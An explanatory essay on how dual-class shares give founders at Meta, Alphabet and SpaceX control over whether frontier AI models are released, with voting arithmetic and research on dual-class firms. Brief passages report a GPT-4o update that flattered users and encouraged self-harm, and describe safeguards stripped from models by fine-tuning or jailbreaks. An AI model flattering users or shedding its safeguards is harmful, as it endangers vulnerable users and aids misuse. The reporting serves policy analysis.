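# Dual-class shares, founder control and the release of frontier AI models

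## How control of a company reaches the decision to release a model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at least as capable as the most advanced systems of its day. A small number of companies build such models, and each decides whether to publish a model for anyone to download, sell access to it, share it with selected users or keep it in-house. At some of these companies, including Meta and SpaceX, a founder holds enough votes to decide who runs the business. Shareholders do not normally vote on products, so a founder's votes affect a model only by keeping people in office or removing them.

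### From shareholders to the release decision

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a corporation's business or oversees those who manage it, unless the statute or the corporation's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, but they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms.

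The board in turn appoints and dismisses the chief executive, subject to the company's bylaws. Because a board usually acts by majority vote, whoever chooses more than half of the directors can decide who holds that job. The chief executive and other managers run the company day to day, which at an AI developer includes deciding when a model is ready and who may use it.

Shareholders vote directly on a few matters, such as amendments to the charter, which *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a chapter of a law treatise, describes as fundamental corporate acts. In *The Delaware Way*, a summary of Delaware corporate law, state officials describe other business decisions as the board's to make. Releasing a model is such a decision, however large its effects.

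At Meta's annual meeting on May 27, 2026, shareholders voted on twelve proposals (Meta, 2026). According to the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*, two came from management, on the election of directors and the choice of auditor, and ten came from shareholders. None would have approved or blocked a particular model. All ten shareholder proposals failed, including one on oversight of AI data use, which won 10.2% of the vote, and one on data protection and generative AI chatbots, which won 6.6%. Such proposals are usually only requests to the board, even when they pass.

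A founder who holds most of the votes cannot directly vote down a model release that the chief executive wants, but can press the directors to intervene. If the directors side with the chief executive, the founder can replace them with directors who will dismiss the chief executive or order a different decision. The founder may never need to replace them, since everyone involved knows the founder has the votes to do so.

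Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is also its chairman and chief executive, and he can vote out the directors who supervise him. The directors still have the legal power to overrule him on a release, and could do so before he managed to replace them, but those who want to keep their seats have a reason not to oppose him.

### Ownership, votes and duties

Economic ownership is a holder's share of a company's value, including dividends and the proceeds of a sale. Voting power is the holder's share of the votes. The two are equal if every share carries one vote, but they differ under dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, lists Zuckerberg's economic ownership as roughly 13% and his voting power as 61%. Supporters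 argue that such structures protect founders from short-term market pressure, while critics argue that they weaken accountability, according to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026).

A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide director elections and most other shareholder votes. The simplest way to become one is to hold more than half of the votes, but the Delaware Code also covers someone with the right to choose a majority of the board. It also covers someone with one third of the votes and managerial authority, if the two together give that person the same power in practice as a majority holder. A founder who runs the company can therefore still count as its controlling shareholder after selling enough shares to hold well under half of the votes.

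SpaceX, which has its own AI division, gives its Class B shares ten votes each and the right to elect a majority of the board, according to its *S-1/A*, a registration document for its stock market listing. Its founder, Elon Musk, holds most of those shares and 85% of all votes, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. At most companies, a board that lost confidence in its chief executive over a model release could dismiss that person without asking shareholders first, but SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk. In their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, called the arrangement more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap.

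Control comes with a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors, officers and controlling shareholders to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders. How far courts will enforce this duty over a product decision is a separate question. In an ordinary corporation, the duty does not extend to the public, including a hospital that suffers a cyberattack carried out with a published model.

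### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale. Both divide the options by access to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that the model learns in training and that determine its outputs. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can change or withdraw the model later.

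| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Everything, unless someone steals or leaks the weights |
| Limited access | Selected partners, customers or researchers | Access through the developer's servers, but not copies that users have downloaded |
| Hosted application | The public, through an app or website | The developer can add filters, close accounts, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model |
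| Paid interface (API) | Outside programmers, who send requests from their own software and can sometimes retrain the model | The same, though customers who built products on the model lose them |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers, with freedom to alter the model | Hosting sites can take the files down, but existing copies keep working |
| Fully open | Anyone, with the training data and code as well | The same, and outsiders also keep the materials for rebuilding the model |

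Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because the model could build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the trusted defenders who received access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Limited access is less secure when recipients can download the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case, but someone leaked the weights to the public within about a week (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*).

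A developer can also use several of these options in turn for one model. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered a paid interface, and published the weights last. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Z.AI, present this as an example of staged release.

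### Why open weights are the hardest case

OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. It went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The paper notes that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies that already exist, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model in the same way.

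A company can withhold a model now and publish it later, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. This matters for corporate control because most remedies available to shareholders and courts come after the decision has been made. Shareholders can vote directors out, a board can dismiss a chief executive, and a new chief executive can reverse the old one's policy. These steps can change what happens to a model behind a paid interface and prevent further open releases, but they cannot undo a release that has already happened.

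Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters on inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of code was enough to do this for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples until it no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

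Developers' most promising defence is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment that compared filtering out text about biological hazards with adding defences after training. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later. Tse and colleagues point out, however, that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a request. They conclude that a given level of dangerous ability should trigger precautions sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

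The last difficulty is that many of the effects of a release fall on outsiders. Researchers who study the model for free and start-ups that build on it gain, while victims of attacks that use it lose. None of them can vote at the annual meeting unless they own shares, and their gains and losses affect the company only indirectly, through its reputation, its sales or the law. The voting structure does not determine whether a founder with full control would give these people's interests more or less weight than ordinary shareholders would.

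### The case for and against openness

Seger and colleagues set out the basic arguments for and against releasing model weights in 2023, shortly after Meta published Llama 2. They identified three benefits of open-source software that people hoped open models would share: outsiders can check the product, more people can improve it, and control over the technology spreads beyond a few firms. They accepted that openness had done far more good than harm in software. But they judged that the risk of extreme harm could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models they expected soon, and that developers should withhold the weights of those models at least at first. They proposed staged release and special access for auditors and researchers to keep much of the benefit.

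The benefits of releasing a model's weights are fairly well documented. Casper and colleagues credit the publication of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. Hospitals or government offices can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to another company. Speakers of smaller languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer would never have done so.

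*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that restricting open weights addresses the wrong problem. It describes how researchers stripped the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. The attack shows that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Closed models still differ from open ones, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training data, cut the customer off or shut down the service.

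The risk of releasing a model also depends on what attackers already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the test of marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. A weak open model adds little by this test, but the report also warns that small additions can accumulate into a large one over many releases.

In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that existing models had arguably not crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks. Fasano and colleagues have since found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They published through Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. They measured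 what attackers could do rather than actual harm, and they acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities.

The claim that openness disperses power bears most directly on founder control. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower barriers to new competitors and give more people influence over how AI develops. Solaiman had already described release as a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk. On this view, a founder who publishes a model permanently gives power away. Because publication can't be reversed, misuse is very hard to correct, but people who have downloaded the model can also keep using it if the founder later raises prices, changes policy or sells the company.

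I expect this to hold much better for the published model than for the company's next one, and the report's sources provide some support for that view.

Releasing a model openly gives other people more control over how it is used, but a founder who controls the company still decides which models to release, on what terms, and whether a successor will follow. Llama 2's licence, for example, did not cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Outsiders' control is also limited because few people have the computing power and expertise to run and retrain the largest open models, and building a rival from scratch takes far more of both.

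The evidence on founder-controlled companies has to show whether founder control changes what companies release and whether anyone else can stop a release. A founder may publish a model for the same commercial reasons that would persuade any other management, in which case the founder's voting control explains little about the decision. Stopping a release requires stop authority, the power of a named person or body to block it, rather than just a right to hear about it or give advice. With open weights, the holder of that authority has to use it before publication.

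## How dual-class shares turn a small stake into a majority of votes

Under dual-class shares, a founder can sell most of a company's shares and still hold a majority of the votes. The founder typically keeps Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public buys Class A shares with one vote each. *Ousted*, a law article by Aran and Pollman, reports that only 3% of companies that went public in 2004, the year Google did, had such a structure. In 2017–2019, founders controlled 19% of newly listed companies through two or more classes of stock.

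### The voting formula

If a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 13 of them, with ten votes each, the founder has 130 votes. Everyone else owns 87 shares with one vote each. The founder therefore has 130 of 217 votes, or 59.9%.

More generally, suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of all shares, each with *k* votes, and all other shares carry one vote. The founder's share of the votes is then:

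*ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

If a founder owns a fraction *a* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has a majority when *ka* is greater than 1 − *a*, or when *a* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With one vote per founder share, that threshold is half the company. With ten votes it is one eleventh, or about 9.1%, and with twenty it is under 5%.

The formula assumes that everyone votes, and small shareholders often don't. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, nearly all the Class B shares were present, but only about 80% of the Class A shares were. By Meta's count, Class B had about 66% of the votes present, compared with 61% of all votes. If the other shareholders cast only 80% of their votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs just 7.4% of the company to win.

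### Selling, issuing and buying back shares

A founder's percentage changes whenever shareholders transfer shares or the company issues or cancels them. High-vote shares normally become one-vote shares when the founder sells them, so for each share sold, the founder loses ten votes and the buyer gains one. The table starts from the founder with 13%.

| Event | Founder's stake afterwards | Founder's votes afterwards |
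| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 59.9% |
| Founder sells a quarter of the stake | 9.8% | 51.9% |
| Founder sells a third of the stake | 8.7% | 48.7% |
| Company issues 20% more stock, with one vote per share | 10.8% | 54.9% |
| Company issues 20% more stock, without votes | 10.8% | 59.9% |
| Company buys back 10% of its stock from other holders | 14.4% | 62.8% |

This company could issue 43% more stock before its founder lost the majority of votes, even if every new share carried a vote. Buybacks increase the founder's share of the votes, because the company cancels other people's votes while the founder's remain. A founder can also sell some shares during a buyback and keep the same percentage.

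Founders who hold both classes can raise a lot of money by selling their one-vote shares first. Elon Musk owns about 849 million Class A shares in SpaceX, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its June 2026 listing. At the expected listing price of $135, these shares were worth about $115 billion, but selling all of them would reduce his share of the vote by only about 1.3 percentage points.

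Paying for acquisitions in stock has a similarly small effect. The filing also described an option to buy Cursor, a software company, with Class A shares at a valuation of $60 billion. At $135 a share, that purchase would have lowered Musk's voting power by about half a percentage point.

### The wedge

The wedge is the gap between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the company's value. For the founder with 13% of the stock and 59.9% of the votes, it is about 47 percentage points.

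Suppose Meta published the weights of a model and lost $1 billion in value as a result. Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 13% of the company, would bear about $130 million of the loss, and other shareholders the rest. Aran and Pollman describe this as the basic worry about unequal votes, since insiders decide for everyone but bear only a fraction of the consequences.

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, reply that controllers usually remain by far the largest individual shareholders, with most of their wealth in the company. They argue that a founder whose stake falls from 51% to 45% has no less reason to want the business to succeed. This is plausible for ordinary business decisions, but less reassuring when a founder has strong personal views about whether AI models should be open, because a wide wedge between votes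 and ownership means the founder bears less of the financial cost of acting on them. The wedge does not indicate whether the founder will favor or oppose openness.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta has a fairly typical dual-class structure. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares as of April 2026. Class B is 13.5% of the stock but has 60.9% of the votes, because each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one. Zuckerberg controls nearly all of the Class B votes.

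Alphabet, Google's parent company, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten, and Class C shares with none. Roughly 45% of its stock is Class C. If 45% of a company's shares have no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs just over 5% of the stock for a majority, rather than the 9.1% needed if every other share had one vote. Alphabet can pay people in Class C shares without weakening its founders' control, and it pays part of its directors' fees that way.

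Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, the document it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting, lists Larry Page as holding 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%. Together they have 52.7% of the votes with about 6% of the stock. They would lose that majority if they sold roughly a tenth of their Class B shares.

Musk's position at SpaceX is much stronger, though published figures for his share of the votes differ. investingLive (2026) reported 85.1%, which was his share before the company sold new stock. In the June filing, his share after the listing was 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, which SpaceX (2026) later announced they had done in full. His share is 84.4% if his options to acquire another 350 million Class B shares are counted, close to the "nearly 85%" that Sonnenfeld and Tian cite.

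| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes per share | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Class A: 1; Class B: 10; Class C: 0 | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 |
| Founders' votes | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% | Musk, 82.3% |
| Founders' share of the stock | About 13% | About 6% together | About 46% |
| Founders' roles | Chairman and chief executive | Directors and employees | Chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer |

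Musk's 46% includes 1.3 billion Class B shares that he keeps only if SpaceX meets certain targets. For most of these shares, the targets include a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. Musk can vote the shares in the meantime, and they carry about a fifth of the company's votes. Without them, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

SpaceX's Class B holders have a separate right to elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which is five of the eight seats. All shareholders elect the other three together. Musk has enough votes to fill every seat, but the separate right would matter if he sold most of his stock.

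Musk can choose most of SpaceX's board as long as he owns a majority of its Class B shares. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, so he must own more than that. This is only about 3.6% of SpaceX's stock, far less than he would need for a majority of all votes. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association that has long opposed dual-class shares, complained to SpaceX that Class B holders' right to elect most of the board would last as long as a single Class B share existed.

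### Transfers, inheritance and sunset clauses

If high-vote shares convert to low-vote shares when sold, a founder cannot sell control along with the stock. At SpaceX, a Class B share becomes a Class A share on almost any sale, gift or pledge. It also converts if the holder signs the voting rights over to someone else, so Musk could not lend his extra votes to an ally.

SpaceX's charter makes exceptions that let holders pass Class B shares to relatives, family trusts and certain nonprofits, and make some transfers for estate planning, without losing the extra votes. Musk's heirs could therefore inherit control of a company that builds frontier models.

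Conversion also raises the voting share of holders who keep their Class B shares. If everyone else at SpaceX converted theirs, Musk's voting share would rise from 82.3% to about 88% without him buying any more shares.

A sunset clause ends the extra votes after a set time or event. Aran and Pollman describe several possible triggers:

- **Time.** High-vote shares convert on a fixed date, such as the tenth anniversary of the listing. The founder with 13% of the stock would drop from 59.9% of the votes to 13% overnight.
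- **Dilution.** The shares convert once they fall below a set fraction of the company. With a floor of 10%, a founder who sold down to 9.9% would go from about 52% of the votes to 9.9%. A floor of 5% would do much less, since a founder with ten-vote shares loses the majority at 9.1% anyway.
- **Departure, death or incapacity.** The shares convert when the founder stops running the company or can no longer do so. This prevents a retired founder or an heir from keeping control.
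- **Transfer.** The shares convert when they leave the founder's hands, as at SpaceX, often with exceptions for family.

Supporters of a time limit usually suggest seven, ten or fifteen years. Sonnenfeld and Tian object that these limits are arbitrary and would have ended Warren Buffett's control of Berkshire Hathaway early in a very successful career. Buffett's record shows that a time limit can harm a company, but one exceptional case can't show how often that would happen. Proposals for mandatory sunsets also raise the question of who would impose them.

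Meta shareholders have proposed that the board move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years (PRI, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). The board opposed the idea in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), arguing that the current structure lets it and management focus on the long term. The proposal could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support.

### Removing SpaceX's chief executive

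Under SpaceX's charter, only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Musk owns 91.6% of those shares. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from pension fund officials who concluded that, "as a mathematical matter", he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Any change to the rights of Class B shares also needs the approval of Class B holders, so other shareholders cannot remove this protection by amending the charter.

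The filing lists no similar protection for Musk's third job, chief technical officer. In principle the board could take that title away, although Musk could replace the directors who did so. If he sold enough stock to lose his majority of Class B, the other Class B holders could remove him from all his protected roles.

A regulator can put pressure on a founder without shareholders' votes. In 2018, for example, Musk agreed to give up the chairmanship of Tesla, his car company, for three years to settle a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Aran and Pollman also found that founders with strong voting control often resign under pressure from poor results, legal trouble, employees or the public. These pressures may build too slowly to stop a particular model release.

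### What controlled companies can skip

Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have independent directors, meaning people without close ties to the company. Nasdaq relaxes this requirement for a "controlled company", in which a person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, and directors who are not independent can choose board candidates and set executives' pay. It still needs a fully independent audit committee.

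SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. Its board judged five of its eight directors to be independent, which is still a majority, but its committee on pay and nominations includes Antonio Gracias, a longtime director who is not one of the five. Meta's committee on pay and nominations has only independent directors, and Meta considers eleven of its twelve board nominees in 2026 independent.

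Independence in this sense concerns only a director's ties to the company. An independent director at Meta may be freer than an employee to question a release, but still holds the seat with Zuckerberg's consent.

### Shares with a fixed percentage of the votes

A founder with ten-vote shares loses voting power when the company issues a lot of voting stock. If the company in the earlier example doubled its number of shares by issuing one-vote stock, its founder's share of the votes would fall from 59.9% to 41%.

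A share with a fixed percentage of the votes keeps that percentage when the company issues more stock, because its number of votes rises in proportion to the votes of all other shares. If the other shares together carry *N* votes, the special share needs *pN*/(1 − *p*) votes to hold a fraction *p* of the total. For 50.1% of the total, that is slightly more than *N*.

The data-analysis company Palantir has used a similar device since it went public. A trust holds its Class F shares for its founders, and Aran and Pollman report that these shares guarantee the founders at least 49.99% of the votes. Anthropic has gone slightly further, with a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. This share is one of the five classes of stock that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

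The gap between founders' share of the votes and their share of the company can become much wider when they are guaranteed a fixed percentage of the votes. Founders with ten-vote shares must keep roughly a tenth of the company to be sure of a majority, which ties some of their wealth to its results. A guaranteed percentage doesn't require them to keep any minimum stake unless the charter adds one.

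### What a majority holder can do without the board

A majority holder can choose directors and defeat any merger, charter amendment or shareholder proposal that comes to a vote. The holder can replace directors faster if shareholders can act by written consent, which means signing a document instead of holding a meeting. SpaceX's charter allows this without advance notice, so Musk could remove a director who opposed a model release and appoint a replacement on the same day.

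SpaceX shareholders other than Musk have trouble getting a proposal onto the ballot. The company's bylaws require anyone making a proposal, other than a nomination for director, to hold 3% of the voting shares for six months. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the expected listing price. The proposer must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. This requires asking Musk, because all the other shareholders together hold less than 18% of the votes.

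Many decisions still start with the board. It issues new shares and declares dividends, and under Delaware law it must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on one. This is why the proposal at Meta asked the board to begin the change to equal votes.

SpaceX's board can also create preferred stock with new voting rights, which could in theory weaken Musk's control. But Nasdaq normally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues stock with votes equal to 20% or more of the existing total, and Musk could replace the directors before they completed a smaller issue.

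The board matters more at Alphabet, where neither founder is chief executive. Sundar Pichai, who is, has less than 1% of the votes. If Page and Brin wanted Google to publish a model that Pichai preferred to keep closed, they would have to agree with each other and then get the board to overrule him.

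## What research on dual-class companies has found

Economists and legal scholars have compared dual-class companies with others for decades, mainly to learn whether unequal votes cost ordinary shareholders money. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, review this work and conclude that the evidence on company value remains inconclusive. In theory, unequal votes could help or hurt shareholders, because a founder whom nobody can vote out can ignore both bad objections and good ones.

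### Controllers who bear little of the cost

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that a founder who controls a company with a small stake is safe from dismissal and bears only a small share of any loss. A majority owner is also safe from dismissal but bears most of any loss. At a company with many small shareholders, the chief executive usually owns little stock but can be dismissed for poor results.

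They express the problem as an inequality. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of a company. A decision would reduce the company's value by *L* but give the founder a private benefit worth *B*, which other shareholders do not share. The founder bears only *aL* of the loss, and so comes out ahead whenever:

*L* < *B* / *a*

An owner of 13% of a company who gains $1 billion privately from a decision profits if it costs the company less than about $7.7 billion. If the cost is $7 billion, the owner loses $910 million on the shares and is still $90 million better off, while the other shareholders lose $6.09 billion.

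| Founder's stake | Company loss at which a $1 billion private benefit stops paying | Other shareholders' part of that loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% (Musk at SpaceX) | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 13% (Zuckerberg at Meta) | $7.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 6% (Page and Brin together at Alphabet) | $16.7 billion | $15.7 billion |
| 4.3% | $23.3 billion | $22.3 billion |

The last row is roughly the smallest stake Zuckerberg could have kept without losing control under a 2016 plan to reclassify the company's stock. Facebook, as Meta was then called, dropped the plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. According to the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, Bebchuk, who was an expert in that lawsuit, and Kastiel have since argued that SB 21, a change in Delaware law, will generally let controllers use such plans.

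Under existing charters, many founders could sell shares without losing control. Bebchuk and Kastiel read the charters of dual-class companies and found that at over 80% of them, the controller could remain assured of control with less than 10% of the stock. At more than 30%, the controller could do so with less than 5%.

Private benefits can be non-financial. One of their examples is a strategy that "would move the world in a direction that the controller favors". This describes a founder who publishes a model at the company's expense out of a belief in openness, or one who withholds a profitable model for fear of how people will use it. By the same arithmetic, an owner of 13% who values withholding a model at $1 billion would give up as much as $7.7 billion of the company's value to withhold it.

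Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that as a controlling founder's stake shrinks, more choices that hurt other shareholders become worthwhile for the founder. They do not claim that founders will always make those choices. They also acknowledge the counterargument that an owner with a very large stake may be more cautious than diversified investors would like.

### A vision that investors cannot check

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Goshen and Hamdani offered a more favorable account of why founders want control. They argued that founders believe their strategy will beat the market and want to carry it out without having to persuade investors at every stage. If the strategy works, all shareholders gain in proportion to what they own.

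Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford's story to explain why founders value control. Investors controlled his first two car companies and wanted to start selling cars while he was still perfecting the design. They shut down the first company and replaced him at the second, which became Cadillac. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani point out that Cadillac also succeeded.

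Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) turned a similar argument into a formal model, which Adams and Ferreira summarize. A founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If all shares carry equal votes, early disappointment can lead to a fight for control, so the founder leans toward the quick project. Extra votes remove that pressure, but they also let an untalented founder shirk.

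Giving away a model could be the slow kind of project if it reduces the developer's sales now but brings a larger business later. But Goshen and Hamdani's theory excludes any fame, pride or political power that only the founder enjoys. A founder's commitment to openness therefore counts as vision if the founder expects it to pay off for all shareholders, and as a private benefit otherwise. Outsiders often cannot tell which it is, because the theory concerns plans whose merits they cannot verify.

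Elon Musk's argument for more control of Tesla, which has a single class of stock, is also hard to classify. In 2025 he told investors that he did not feel comfortable "building a robot army" there if shareholders might then oust him on the advice of consulting firms. He may have meant that impatient investors would ruin a profitable plan, or that he wanted personal power over the robots.

Founders may also get their way without extra votes. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Jiang and Laux (2024) in which a board that cares only about shareholders often defers to a chief executive with a strong vision, even when it believes the executive is wrong, because overruling them would weaken their motivation. A board at a company with one vote per share might let a release go ahead for this reason.

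### Why counts of dual-class companies differ

Dual-class companies made up 6.6% of initial public offerings (IPOs) in 2000 and 41.1% (37 of 90) in 2025, according to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). Among technology IPOs, the 2025 figure was 48.4%. Adams and Ferreira take each company's status from Ritter's data but report a rise from about 10% to about 35% over the same years.

Most of the disagreement comes from choices about what to count:

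- **Which companies.** Adams and Ferreira leave out companies with a partnership structure known as an UP-C, which often has two share classes for tax reasons. If they keep every offering, including shell companies that raise money to buy another business, the dual-class share peaks near 60% in 2020–21. In their main sample it peaks at about 40%.
- **Who has the votes.** Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found that dual-class companies of all kinds made up roughly 30% of IPOs in 2017–2019. Founder-controlled ones alone made up 19%, compared with 3% in 1994–2006.
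- **Number or value.** Dual-class companies tend to be large. Howell (2017) found that they were 12.3% of IPOs in 2003–2013 but raised 28% of the money.
- **New or established companies.** Field and Lowry (2022) found that dual-class structures became more common among new listings while their share of the S&P 1500, an index of established companies, fell from roughly 12% to 7%.

Ritter's figure for 2004, the year Google listed, is 6.9%, while Aran and Pollman give 3%. The figures for some years are also erratic because the samples are small. Ritter's 2023 sample has only nine technology IPOs, so reclassifying one would move the technology figure by 11 percentage points.

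The average dual-class company is also quite unlike Meta. In Field and Lowry's sample of IPOs from 1988 to 2017, only about a third of dual-class IPOs were founder firms. The chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of them, and a parent company held the extra votes in about 22%. Most studies below compare all dual-class companies with all others, which may hide any effects specific to founders with a majority of the votes.

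### Company value and the wedge

Researchers often measure a company's value with Tobin's q, which compares its market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A higher figure means investors expect the company to earn more from its assets.

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built the first comprehensive dataset of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic ownership. In regressions that held other factors fixed, company value was higher where insiders had more economic ownership and lower where they had more votes.

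They then tried to correct for the fact that companies choose their own voting structures. The effect of votes lost almost all statistical significance, while the effect of ownership generally remained. Adams and Ferreira consider the correction unreliable, but they read this and older work as a sign that low insider ownership may harm company value more than high insider voting power does. If so, a founder who sells stock but keeps control would be more of a concern than one with the same votes and a large stake.

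*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Masulis, Wang and Xie, looks at what insiders do with their control. Its largest sample has 2,440 yearly observations of 503 dual-class companies from 1995 to 2003. For each company, the researchers divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the economic ownership. Where this ratio was higher:

- each dollar of the company's cash added less to the value of outsiders' shares;
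- chief executives received more pay;
- share prices responded worse to announcements of acquisitions;
- large capital investments contributed less to shareholder value.

The patterns were stronger where insiders had more than half the votes. They fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory well, particularly the results on acquisitions and investment, where a founder has the most room to pursue personal ambitions. But Masulis and colleagues did not try to establish cause, and their ratio cannot separate the effect of holding many votes from the effect of holding few shares.

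### How the valuation premium fades

A founder's extra votes might help a young company but harm it as it ages, because the founder's knowledge is most valuable early on and their stake tends to shrink over time. In *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (2024), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste tested this idea on American IPOs from 1980 to 2019. They paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies that had gone public within two years of them and were similar in industry, size and earlier profits.

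At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. With further statistical controls, the difference stayed positive through the sixth year. From the seventh year on, the dual-class companies had a Tobin's q about 0.2 lower than their matches.

The early premium appeared only at companies with founder-managers younger than 49, where it was about 0.7. The later discount was concentrated at companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of ownership had widened. On average, this gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over the first eight years, as insiders' ownership fell from 44% to 34%.

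Kim and Michaely (2019) studied 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones were worth roughly 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but as they aged, their value, profit margins, labor productivity and output of innovations declined more than those of single-class companies. Announcing a return to equal votes raised the share price of mature companies by 4.4% but had no effect for young ones.

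These results support Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, that extra votes expire after a set period unless unaffiliated shareholders agree to an extension. Meta and Alphabet are both well past the seventh year after listing, and SpaceX has only just listed. But an average across hundreds of companies is weak evidence about any of these three, and few companies in the samples are close to them in size.

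In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, presented a preliminary comparison of dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses. IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018) reports that his staff studied 157 IPOs from the previous 15 years, 71 with sunsets and 86 without. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets.

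In *SEC Commissioner Robert Jackson and Perpetual Dual Class Shares*, Sharfman (2018) objected that Jackson's staff had used a crude version of Tobin's q, and that many of the companies had listed too recently to reveal long-term effects. The staff had also put Google in the sunset group because its extra votes would end when its founders died, and Sharfman asked why such a distant sunset would affect the share price within a few years. This is a serious problem for a comparison meant to isolate the benefit of a sunset, although Jackson said that his staff had reached similar results by another method. Later work by Cremers and colleagues gives better evidence that the premium fades, but it does not show that a sunset would prevent this.

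### Returns to investors

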